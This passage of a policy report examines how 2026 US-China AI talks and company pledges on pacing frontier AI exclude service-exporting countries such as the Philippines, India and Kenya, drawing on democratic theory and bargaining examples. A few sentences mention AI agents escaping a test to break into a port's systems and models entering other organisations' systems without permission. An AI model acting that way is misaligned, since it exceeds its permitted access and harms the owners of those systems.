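In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely. Such a law could bind companies that would not otherwise cooperate. Like the California bill of 2024, it would also affect people abroad who have no vote on it.

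### The Washington summit

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The American side, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

The visit ended on 25 September with two agreements on AI. The governments set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits, and promised to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an incident. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI"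 throughout.

*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that an American official compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese port's computers, Beijing might think the US government had attacked it. The channel would give Washington a quick way to explain, but it would not oblige the company to stop testing.

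The summit between Trump and Xi produced no binding agreement on AI. Mills reports that Trump wanted to leave regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi said AI should always remain under human control. Executives from OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google attended the state dinner, so the companies had a chance to speak to the two leaders' officials.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent announced the launch of the dialogue in November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

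Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the understanding unclear. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The first phrase could cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the start of a large operation. A person could also be "involved" by approving a list of targets in a few seconds. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

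The understanding does not appear to affect how fast companies develop AI. Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their technological lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Countries that hope to earn money by hosting data centres could lose business as a result.

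| Date in 2026 | Who took part | Result | Role of other governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Heads of four AI companies, in public statements | Support for a slower pace; one commitment by Anthropic | None |
| 23–25 September, Washington | Trump, Xi and their officials; AI executives at the dinner | A dialogue and a promised incident channel | None documented |
| 29 September, Washington | Trump and leaders of six companies | Voluntary safety controls | None documented |
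| 19 November, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | An understanding on military decisions | None documented |

White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers elsewhere had mixed reactions to the companies' call. But they were reacting after the call had been published, and no outside government had a procedure for objecting to any of these results.

None of the eight countries was present at the talks. The Philippines came closest in Shenzhen because it is the only one in APEC, but membership gave it no place in the meeting between Trump and Xi. Pakistan, a Security Council member, could hear Altman and Amodei speak there in the week of the Washington summit. India, Bangladesh, Kenya, Egypt, South Africa and Costa Rica had no comparable contact with the talks.

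### What a slowdown would mean for outsourced work

Slowing frontier AI development would delay only the job losses that depend on better models. In an invented example, a call centre in Cebu has 100 agents. Current models could do the work of 40 once clients connect them to their systems. The next generation could do the work of another 30, and the remaining 30 handle disputes that will still need a person for many years. Clients take two years to install a suitable system. The next generation arrives in one year at the present pace, or in two with a slowdown.

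| Agents | When their jobs end at the present pace | When their jobs end with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 40 whom current models could replace | After 2 years | After 2 years |
| 30 whom the next generation could replace | After 3 years | After 4 years |
| 30 who handle disputes | Not in this period | Not in this period |

The slowdown keeps 30 people in work for one more year but doesn't help the 40 who lose their jobs first. If current models could already replace 60 agents and the next generation only 10 more, the slowdown would keep just 10 people in work for that extra year.

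The second version may be more accurate for simple call-centre work. Models can already handle routine questions, yet Philippine outsourcing is still growing. This suggests the timing depends heavily on how quickly clients install the technology and whether it is profitable. A slowdown would probably help Indian software engineers more, since newer models can take on longer and harder projects.

Clients might even automate sooner if AI research slowed. Some companies put off buying an AI system because they expect a better one in six months, and slower progress would give them less reason to wait. Developers could also put more effort into selling their existing systems. On the day of the White House accord, 17 days after Altman had endorsed a slower pace, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

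An extra year or two could still be enough for the Philippine government to retrain many of the outsourcing workers it has promised to help, or for firms to move into better-paid services. But a slower decline is easier to ignore, and some Philippine graduates would train for call-centre jobs that were going to disappear later.

Amodei's plan also judges readiness by the safety of the models. Companies would take the time needed to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He includes "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI, but none of his three steps requires anyone to wait until displaced workers have found other jobs. A developer could release a model as soon as it passed its safety tests, even if workers in Cebu were not prepared for it.

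Slowing down would have drawbacks for these countries too. A Kenyan clinic or a Pakistani freelancer could keep using existing models but would wait longer for better ones, perhaps including the first to work well in a local language. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and any delay would hurt people in poorer countries too. Many small firms, though, are limited more immediately by a lack of money, skills or a reliable connection than by the quality of the best model.

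Safer AI development may benefit exporters mainly by protecting the internet, which call centres and freelancers need for their work. If a swarm of agents disabled large parts of it, as Amodei fears, they would lose their income at once, and foreign clients might permanently move the work back home. The eight countries therefore have a strong interest in safer development even if it saves few jobs from automation.

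### Why the talks are so small

The companies and the two governments can defend talking among themselves by arguing that only they can slow frontier development. Kenya, for example, cannot delay a model it isn't building. The 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning end between March and September 2027, while the UN's second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, is only meant to produce agreement on common priorities. Governments are also unlikely to discuss a serious security failure frankly in front of 193 delegations.

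Talks among a few parties can benefit people outside them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* cites analysts who valued the summit's working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. The Philippines, an American ally in a territorial dispute with China, has as much to gain from that as almost any country.

But this defence depends on the participants using their power, and so far they have not agreed to slow anything down. They have set up a dialogue, promised a channel and accepted voluntary audits. These steps are useful, but they include no emergency slowdown that consultation could have delayed, so other governments could have commented on, for example, the definition of an incident.

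Third countries will bear effects that nobody in these talks has a duty to consider. Company heads answer to their boards and investors, and the two presidents put their own countries first. Amodei argues for a form of pacing that would preserve the American lead in AI. A Philippine labour minister might instead have asked for advance notice of agents that can run a whole customer-service operation, or for money from developers for retraining, but nobody in the talks had much reason to propose either.

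The incident channel has a similar gap. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. If AI agents got into a Dhaka bank's systems this way, the channel would connect only the United States and China, and Bangladesh would depend on one of them to pass on the warning.

### Whether others could join later

Neither government has publicly offered other countries a way to take part in the dialogue. The AI passages in their September statements don't mention other countries, observers or any duty to report to the UN. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the American science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That seems to rule out turning the talks into a wider forum, at least under this administration.

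China calls its dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). It also offers other countries a separate forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which brought together 29 countries in July. Joining might give a government some influence over Chinese policy, but it doesn't let that government take part in the talks with Washington.

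The third step in Amodei's first essay included "other democratic governments", so India, the Philippines or Costa Rica could reasonably have claimed a part in it. In his November summary of that step, the United States pursues coordination with China, and the other governments are no longer mentioned.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariffs to settle. India, a G20 member, could ask the United States and China to share incident warnings with other countries. South Africa is also a member, but Trump said in 2025 that he would not invite it. The United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

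## Whether exposure should give a country a say

The eight countries had no part in the autumn talks on the pace of frontier AI, and most of them have had little influence elsewhere. That doesn't necessarily mean anyone has wronged them. Decisions in one country often lead to job losses in another, and nobody expects the people who lose their jobs to vote on those decisions. Political philosophers have argued about such cases for decades.

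### The argument from affected interests

The case for including exposed countries runs as follows:

1. People whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it.
2. Decisions about frontier AI greatly affect people in countries that export services.
3. So people in those countries should have a part in decisions about frontier AI.

Philosophers call the first premise the all-affected principle. The American political scientist Robert Dahl stated it in 1970, and Robert Goodin made an influential case for it in a 2007 paper. Goodin began with the problem that a democracy can't decide by vote who its voters are, because it would already need voters to do so. Most countries choose voters by nationality and territory. Goodin thought these were only stand-ins for interests that depend on one another, which people who live near each other usually have, and that it would make more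 sense to use the interests themselves. A reader's notes on *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2021) give the example of a government's fishing quota, which binds only its own fishermen but affects all the others too.

In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray use an example from a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the sky to cool the planet. Some countries get better weather and others get worse storms, and the losers have no democratic way to object. A developer in California that releases a model is in a somewhat similar position. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies the principle directly to AI, and allows for people to have their say through open consultation or representatives.

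The second premise is weaker than it looks, because job losses in Cebu depend both on a developer's decision to release a model and on an American phone company's decision to replace its call center agents with it. The second decision affects the agents more directly, and frontier AI governance has little influence over it. The premise is still plausible for the Philippines, because outsourcing revenue equals about 8 percent of GDP and the phone company can't use a model until a developer releases it.

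The conclusion is also about the people at risk, so it supports a seat for the Philippine government only if that government represents them.

### Who counts as affected

Suppose a developer must either release a model now or hold it back for a year. If it releases the model, workers in Cebu lose work. If it waits, a clinic in Kenya goes without a better tool. Suppose also that only those whose situation actually changes may vote on the decision. The workers would then be entitled to vote only if the decision is to release, and the clinic only if the decision is to wait, so nobody could know who is entitled to vote until the vote is over.

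Goodin saw this problem and concluded that the principle must cover everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. That includes nearly everybody, since people could always spend the same money and effort on something else. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, quotes him as saying that this would give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". Goodin accepts this as an ideal but not as a practical plan.

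Lagerspetz objects that people adopted the principle to draw boundaries, and on Goodin's reading it draws none. It also doesn't identify a second-best arrangement, because the reasons the whole world can't decide together may apply equally to the next largest group. The principle includes the eight countries, but it includes Norway and Bolivia on the same terms, so the eight gain no extra claim to a say from their exposure.

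Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, propose that influence should rise with the stakes, which would make exposure count for more. Fung and Gray point out that something like this already happens in parent-teacher associations, which leave out neighbours with no child at the school. But governments would have to agree on how to measure the stakes. On national exposure scores, the United Kingdom (0.329) and the United States (0.323) would get more weight than the Philippines (0.252). The Philippines would do better if the measure were the share of export income from exposed work, and every government would presumably favour the measure that suited it.

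Giving every country an equal vote could leave exposed countries worse off than Goodin (2011) expects. His *Democratically Binding* argues that including people without a stake does no harm, because they will vote at random and cancel one another out. But if the eight countries voted together and the other 185 UN members voted at random, the eight would get the result they wanted only about 72 percent of the time. In practice, governments don't vote at random, and many of the 185 have companies that buy customer service and would like it to be cheaper.

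### Votes for those whom a rule binds

The main rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people whom a government can bind or coerce. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds it more convincing because enforceable laws shape a person's whole life and carry a risk of domination, against which a vote gives some protection. By contrast, when several firms bid for a government contract, their employees may have a great deal to lose, but nobody thinks they should help choose the winner. Miller thinks people in this position are usually owed fair consideration of their interests, sometimes consultation, and only rarely a part in the decision.

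Miller's example is very close to outsourcing, where workers in Manila and Cairo depend on contracts that someone else awards. The two principles give different answers for several of the decisions that matter to such workers:

| Decision | Could it affect service exporters? | Does it bind people there? |
|---|---|---|
| An American phone company replaces its agents in Cebu with AI | Yes, directly | No |
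| A developer releases a more capable model | Yes, if clients adopt it | No |
| The EU regulates AI systems whose output people in the EU use | Yes | Yes, for example an Egyptian firm that sorts job applications for a German client |
| The United States requires licences for chips going to Egypt | Yes, but with little effect on outsourced jobs | Yes, since the law can reach companies outside the United States |
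| A few states ban advanced AI development everywhere | Yes | Yes, if they enforce the ban abroad |

Under the all-subjected principle, exporters have their strongest claim to a say in European law and American chip rules, and almost no claim to a say in the decisions most likely to eliminate jobs there. *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) describes access to computing power under Pax Silica as conditional on political alignment, with the terms set in Washington. Refusing to sell isn't normally coercion, but a country that can't buy advanced chips elsewhere may see little difference between the two.

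The rival principle also has trouble with boundaries. Goodin, in his chapter in Fung and Gray (2024), *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, notes that states now claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for planning terrorism or counterfeiting their currency, so this principle would also give a great many foreigners a vote. Miller replies that a merely hypothetical threat of prosecution doesn't shape anyone's life, and that states should stop making laws with such a long reach. Applied to chips, his reply would mean that the United States should narrow its rules rather than let Egyptians vote there. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, rejects the principle whether subjection means a legal duty or coercion. Song, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, rejects both principles and argues that the state should set the limits of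 the electorate.

Goodin's 2024 chapter has a more usable suggestion, which is that distant people might vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them. He thinks people's claim to a shared vote comes from dealing with each other often, deeply, predictably and on many subjects, not from living near one another, which used to make such dealings more likely. A call-centre agent in Cebu talks to Americans all day and depends on them for her wages, but only on a narrow range of subjects. Under Goodin's suggestion, she might vote on rules for AI in customer service but not on American schools.

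### The loaned bus

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick denied that being affected by a decision gives anyone a right to a say in it. In *Equality, Envy, Exploitation, Etc*, a chapter of his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines someone who lends a bus to a group for a year. The group comes to depend on the bus, and when the owner returns, they demand a say in what happens to it. Nozick thinks their claim has no merit, even if they kept the bus in good repair. He also argues that the musicians in Arturo Toscanini's orchestra had no right to vote on whether the conductor retired, even though his retirement would have cost them their well-paid jobs.

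An American company that sends its billing calls to Manila for 20 years and then takes them back is much like the bus owner. The Philippines also gained from companies' freedom to move work. When American companies moved those calls abroad, the Americans who had answered them got no vote on Philippine industrial policy.

But those Americans could vote for a government with power over their employers, and the US government ran a programme of retraining and income support for workers who lost their jobs to trade. The agents in Manila have no such power over an American client. The bus comparison also fails if the borrowers helped to build the bus. AI systems learned partly from the work of people they may replace, like the Philippine content writer whose edits trained her employer's system. A defender of Nozick would answer that she was paid for her work and that her contract gave her no share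 in the result.

Nozick's argument is much weaker when applied to catastrophic risk. It covers only decisions that someone has a right to make, and it excludes acts that kill or injure others. A company may have the right to end a contract, but not to expose people in Dhaka to a serious risk of death. On this view, the eight countries have a stronger claim to a say on the safety of frontier models than on automation, but every other country has the same claim on safety, whatever work it exports.

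### Local knowledge and compliance

Two practical arguments for inclusion don't depend on anyone's rights. One is that excluded countries know things that rule-makers don't. Okolo and Raji cite the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which dozens of African experts helped write. The strategy sorts risks by kind rather than by level, as the EU does. Its four kinds include environmental damage, such as electronic waste, and structural problems, such as unemployment. These experts had reason to think of such risks, since African countries have long experienced pollution from foreign mining and oil companies.

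Rule-makers could get such knowledge by consulting people without giving them a vote, which works when the rule-makers know what to ask. A committee in Brussels might ask Kenyan data workers about their pay and never learn that the workers rate chatbot answers under time pressure, which could make the ratings less reliable. People who help set the agenda can raise subjects that others hadn't thought of, so this argument supports giving exposed countries a part in drafting the rules more than it supports giving them a vote.

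The other practical argument is that countries may not follow rules made without them. This argument is weak for rules on training frontier models, since none of the eight countries has a developer that could break them. It is stronger for rules that apply after training, because anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose weights are public, and a system for reporting AI incidents would miss many if banks and police in poorer countries took no part.

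But countries excluded from rulemaking don't always defy the rules. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* predicts that many states, lacking the capacity to regulate frontier AI themselves, will import rules and tools they had no voice in making. A government with three officials working on AI may adopt a European law in full and enforce very little of it. A say in writing the law would improve enforcement if the government neglected it out of resentment, but not if it lacked staff.

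### The case for small groups

Fewer governments can usually agree faster. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance of refusing a text, and a single refusal blocks it. Two governments would then agree 96 percent of the time, ten 82 percent and 193 only 2 percent. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes a choice between cohesion with few members and breadth with thin commitments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the premature development of superintelligence. They would be the only initial members of its executive council and could later admit states with significant power or leverage over AI. The proposal keeps the number of parties low to keep the agreement flexible.

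This is a good argument against giving 193 governments a veto, but a weak one against giving them a say, because one refusal can't block the text under a majority vote or a duty to consult before deciding. Capable states can also obstruct agreement. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cites a report in the Times that the United States had insisted on a statement that left out existential risk, environmental effects and the United Nations. The United States then refused to sign. The 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing involved only two governments and still produced no agreement to slow down.

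Small groups sometimes take on more issues or members. The Lowy Institute's *The minilateral moment is passing* describes how the G20 began with economic coordination after the 2008 financial crisis and became slower as it took on climate finance, health and AI. Pax Silica more than tripled its membership in eight months.

The draft agreement on superintelligence is meant to assure the United States and China that nobody else is advancing AI either. If the two countries enforced this on others, they would be binding people abroad, and a smaller council would leave more of those people without a say. Even those who would give votes only to people under a government's power would then have to take the outsiders' claim seriously.

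Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a different case for a narrow forum. He thinks that addressing extreme risks and wider social issues in one summit confuses both and weakens the result. He also thinks that security risks need technical experts and their own channels, and that the United States is more likely to join if the agenda is short. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) sets out a similar two-track plan, with one track for a smaller group of countries with advanced AI and another for broader discussion of AI's opportunities for the public.

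The two problems do call for different expertise. An engineer who can tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon may know nothing about severance pay. But releasing a model can affect both safety and jobs. Under the two-track plan, the countries with the power to delay a release would be in the first track, and the call-centre exporters would probably be in the second. A modest link between the tracks would help, such as a duty on the first to give the second early notice of models that can run a whole customer-service operation. The plan also lists AI governance experience and geographical diversity as possible grounds for admission to the first track, which might let in Kenya, a member of the testing network.

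### Money instead of a seat

If a worldwide vote is impossible, Goodin suggests, according to the notes on his 2007 paper, that international law could instead require those who decide to compensate the people whose interests they harm. For frontier AI, the best-known scheme of this kind is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large.

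How much this would help an exporting country depends on how the money is divided. A hypothetical company that earned $200 billion and had promised a fund 10 percent of everything above $100 billion would pay in $10 billion. If the fund divided that equally among the world's people, the Philippines, with about 1.4 percent of the world's population, would get about $140 million. The industry's low forecast for 2028 puts outsourcing revenue there about $1.2 billion below what it would take to keep all 1.9 million workers, so the payment would cover roughly 12 percent of the gap. A fund that paid according to lost export income could cover the whole gap, but it would first have to establish which losses AI had caused.

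Someone must also choose the formula, the threshold and the evidence that counts, and the recipients will want a part in that choice. The question of who gets a say therefore remains under compensation, but it now applies to the fund. If the compensation is a voluntary promise, the company can also write the terms to suit itself.

Payment still has advantages. It doesn't slow a decision down, and a laid-off agent may prefer six months' wages to having her ambassador speak in Geneva. It could also take the form of skills and equipment. A report from Fudan University argues that inclusion depends more on capability than on seats, because adding developing countries to a list of signatories is much easier than enabling them to evaluate models and regulate what they buy. But no fund could make up for a catastrophe, which might leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Money can reasonably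 replace a say over lost contracts, if it is actually paid, but not a say over the risk of losing control of AI.

### Who speaks for the call-centre workers

In the low forecast, Philippine outsourcing earns more in 2028 than in 2025 but employs 50,000 fewer people. A finance minister could be fairly content with that result, but the 50,000 people who lose out would not be, and they are a small part of the electorate.

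On the public record, the eight governments have spoken more for industry and investors than for these workers. India left jobs out of the New Delhi Declaration the same week investors pledged more than $200 billion. Costa Rica asked for compatible national rules, which would mainly help firms, and the Philippines negotiated over an industrial zone. Hickok and colleagues observe that the AI summits often resemble trade shows. Part of the reason may be whom governments send, since a technology secretary represented the Philippines in Seoul and a labour secretary might have asked for something else.

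In the governments' defence, export revenue pays the wages of the workers who remain, and a country that resisted AI could lose its contracts to one that didn't. The Philippine government has promised retraining at home, where it has the power to provide it. Officials may also have raised the issue of jobs in private, as few of these negotiations are public.

Workers can't easily go around their governments. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that states still act as gatekeepers, so companies and campaigners work within the limits governments set. According to Lagerspetz, representation counts as participation only if people can authorise their representative. A voter in Cebu helps choose a president, but she has hardly authorised an official to accept the loss of her job in return for a data centre.

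Goodin describes guardians as people who act for those who can't vote themselves. Good guardians know those people's interests and are willing to act on them even when they have to give something up. A trade ministry may lack both qualities when it represents call-centre agents, while a union or a labour ministry is more likely to have them. The ILO already has a suitable arrangement, in which each member country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, who all vote independently. A similar rule for the UN's AI dialogue would at least include a workers' delegate from each country, though that delegate might come from another industry, such as the docks, if few call-centre agents belong to unions.

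### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Others would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures.

| Disagreement | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do releases of frontier models cost exporters jobs? | Fact | Hiring and departures by age, before and after clients adopt new models |
| Do larger groups agree more slowly, or on less? | Fact | Comparing talks of different sizes on similar subjects |
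| Do countries neglect rules they had no part in writing? | Fact | Comparing enforcement in countries with similar budgets, some of which helped to write the rules |
| Does having a great deal at stake earn a vote, or only a fair hearing? | Value | No data |
| Can money make up for having no say? | Value | No data on the principle, though workers could say what they would accept |
| Do governments represent their exposed workers? | Both | Negotiating records, and a view on how far a government may trade some people's jobs for national income |

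*Who Should Decide?* (2024) questions the assumption, shared by both main principles, that democracy is valuable for its own sake. If democracy is partly a means to other ends, the right group of decision-makers depends on what one most wants to protect. Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe next year could consistently want two governments to set the pace of frontier AI and 193 to decide how to share the proceeds.

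## What exposed countries can bargain with

Exposed countries need more than a good moral claim, because it doesn't oblige anyone to listen. They also need something that AI developers, or the governments behind them, want. The Philippines could refuse American law in its industrial zone because it owned the land, and India got into Pax Silica because Washington wanted its market and engineers. How much a country can ask for depends on what each side would lose without a deal.

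### What each side loses without a deal

Suppose an American developer wants to sell its AI models in a country whose government demands a yearly payment for retraining call-centre workers. With invented figures, the developer would earn $100 million a year there, and local users would gain $60 million. If the talks fail, the developer earns nothing, and the users turn to a rival's model that gives them a gain of $40 million. The developer would therefore lose $100 million and the country $20 million. If the two sides share the benefit of a deal equally, then:

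payment = (developer's loss without a deal − country's loss without a deal) ÷ 2

The developer pays $40 million, which leaves each side $60 million better off than it would be without a deal. Small changes in the circumstances make a large difference to the payment:

| Situation | Developer's loss | Country's loss | Payment to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's model is available | $100m | $20m | $40m |
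| No rival's model is available | $100m | $60m | $20m |
| There is a rival, but the developer can recover $60m by selling through a foreign cloud company | $40m | $20m | $10m |
| There is a rival, and the US threatens a tariff that would cost the country $50m | $100m | $70m | $15m |
| The same, but the tariff would cost $100m | $100m | $120m | −$10m |

The United States never has to impose the tariff, because the threat alone increases what the country would lose if talks failed. In the last row, the country pays the developer, perhaps through a tax break. Real negotiators don't know each other's losses this precisely and may not share the benefit equally. A government may want a rule or a seat on a committee instead of money, but the same losses determine how much it can demand.

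The example suggests three tests for anything a country might bargain with:

1. Can the country withhold it?
2. What would withholding it cost the country?
3. Can the other side get it elsewhere?

### India's market

When the United States and India announced the outline of a trade deal in February 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer welcomed the opening of a market of over 1.4 billion people (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on Joint Statement for a Trade Deal*, 2026). India can withhold access to that market, as it showed in 2020 when it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. American developers could not easily replace the Indian market, since China, the only other country of that size, is largely closed to them.

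Giving up American models would hurt India, which weakens its bargaining position. Its IT firms need the best models to keep their foreign clients, and most of the alternatives are Chinese. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites an analysis by the think tank RAND of visits to the main chatbot websites in August 2025, in which American models had about 93 percent of the traffic and Chinese ones about 6 percent. India's population also overstates its value to developers, because a student on a free plan brings in far less revenue than an American company with 10,000 subscriptions.

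India has used its market mainly to delay American demands. In its first fact sheet on the February deal, the White House said that India would remove its digital services taxes and had committed to negotiate rules on digital trade. The White House then removed the tax promise from the fact sheet, according to *US Revises India Trade Deal Factsheet, Drops Pulses Tariff Demand*. In *India-US trade deal* (Surabhi, 2026), a senior Indian official said that the two governments would settle digital trade later, as part of a full agreement.

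India and the United States were still discussing digital taxes, the storage of data inside India and the regulation of online platforms in June, according to The Week's *The last mile home* (2026). In November, an American trade team also raised AI, data security and intellectual property, though an Indian official said this was separate from the formal negotiations (Business Standard, *AI, data safety, intellectual property issues on US trade team agenda*, 2026). The trade agreement was still only a proposal when another round of talks ended on 2 December (India New England News, *India, U.S. Conclude Latest Round of Bilateral Trade Agreement Talks*, 2026).

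India has so far kept much of its freedom to make its own digital rules, more than most of the eight have. But it has gained no influence over American models, and its main aim in the talks is lower tariffs on Indian exports. If it gives up a digital rule in return for lower tariffs, it can't use the same concession to get a say in how developers test their models.

### Taxes on digital services

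A tax on foreign technology companies has advantages as a bargaining tool, but it is vulnerable to American pressure. A parliament can pass one without outside approval, and a company can't avoid it by moving, because its customers stay where they are. India and Pakistan have both tried it, and both backed down when the United States pressed them.

India had taxed foreign companies' online advertising revenue since 2016. In March 2025 it announced that it would scrap the 6 percent levy, after President Trump threatened new tariffs from 2 April (Reuters' *India to scrap digital ad tax, easing US concerns* (2025)). The levy ended on 1 April. *India to scrap 6% equalisation levy on digital ads* (Khan, 2025) put the lost revenue at more than 30 billion rupees a year, or roughly $350 million. The concession did little to protect India from tariffs. In February 2026 it was still negotiating to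 lower American tariffs on its goods to 25 percent and then 18 percent.

Pakistan gave way faster. Its 5 percent tax on digital sales by foreign companies took effect on 1 July 2025, and on 30 July the government waived it retroactively from 1 July. A senior tax official told Rana (2025), in *Pakistan removes hurdle in trade deal with US*, that the American administration had demanded the waiver. American companies had already objected to the tax as discriminatory through the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *USPBC Comments on Pakistan's Proposed Digital Presence Proceeds Tax Act 2025*. The waiver covers all foreign firms, so Chinese sellers benefit too.

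Pakistan may have got something in return, since its finance minister was in Washington for trade talks that day, but the tax official quoted by Dawn did not know the terms. The law is still in force, so a later government could end the exemption without going back to parliament.

Pakistan's tax would probably have applied to AI. It covered cloud and online software services that are automated and need little or no human help, a description that fits customer-service chatbots. But it applied only to sales in Pakistan. When a company in Texas replaces a freelancer in Lahore with a chatbot, the sale takes place in the United States, so Pakistan can't tax it. Countries that lose outsourced work can tax AI use at home, but they mostly can't tax the use abroad that replaces their workers.

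In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals (Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026)). India sells the United States goods worth tens of billions of dollars a year, so trying such a tax again would risk far more than a $350 million levy could raise. The tariff would mostly hurt factory workers rather than call centre workers, because it applies only to goods.

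The threat may be weaker than it sounds, because more than a dozen countries already have such taxes and in February the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had set country by country under emergency powers. But Trump has other legal routes and has used them against a much stronger opponent, the European Union. In July he announced an investigation of its trade practices over its fines on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. Bangladesh or Costa Rica would have reason to hesitate if even the EU can't regulate these companies without risking a trade dispute.

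### Kenyan workers against Meta

In Kenya, workers have put more pressure on a frontier developer than their government has. Meta hired Sama, a Nairobi outsourcing firm, to review violent and abusive Facebook posts. Some reviewers earned as little as $1.50 an hour, according to TIME. One reviewer, Daniel Motaung, tried to form a union and lost his job. In May 2022 he sued both companies, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting, which they deny.

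Meta replied that it had never employed Motaung and that a Kenyan court could not try a company that wasn't registered in Kenya. The employment court rejected the argument about registration in February 2023, and the court of appeal dismissed Meta's appeal in September 2024. But Motaung still hasn't had a trial, and the court postponed another ruling in February 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. Another 30 former moderators sued the same companies in 2026 for 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million (Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

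The lawsuits worried the government enough that it tried to change the law. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its problem to President William Ruto. In December 2024 Ruto told an audience in Nairobi that the law had changed, "so nobody will take you to court again on any matter". TIME found that the bill was still in the Senate and that Ruto had misdescribed it. It would stop workers from bringing the contractors' clients, such as Meta or OpenAI, into their lawsuits, but it would not protect contractors such as Sama.

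The Senate majority leader, who drafted the bill, called this the industry's "ask". The workers who petitioned against the bill say he also confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments from Kenya (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*). Meta told TIME that it had not lobbied for the change.

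The bill later passed the Senate. In June 2026 the High Court refused to stop it, saying that a bill is not yet a law and the National Assembly could still amend it (Lawi, 2026, *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill*). In July the bill was before the Assembly, and unions were demanding changes to three of its clauses (Kipruto, 2026, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*). Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer leading the cases against Meta, thinks the cases could continue even if the bill passes, because they rest on constitutional rights.

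Ruto's argument deserves some weight because Kenya has many unemployed young people and competes with India and the Philippines for this work. Sama had also considered moving to Uganda. The government believed that Meta could easily get the work done elsewhere, and it was probably right.

### The smart-glasses contract

Sama stopped moderating Facebook posts in 2023 but continued labelling data for Meta's AI. In February 2026, some of its workers told two Swedish newspapers that they had been reviewing video from Meta's smart glasses, including footage of people undressing and having sex. Meta ended the contract within two months. Sama said it had tried and failed to keep the work, and announced 1,108 redundancies (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026).

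The workers got six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement called the decision retaliation for speaking out. The timing is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it.

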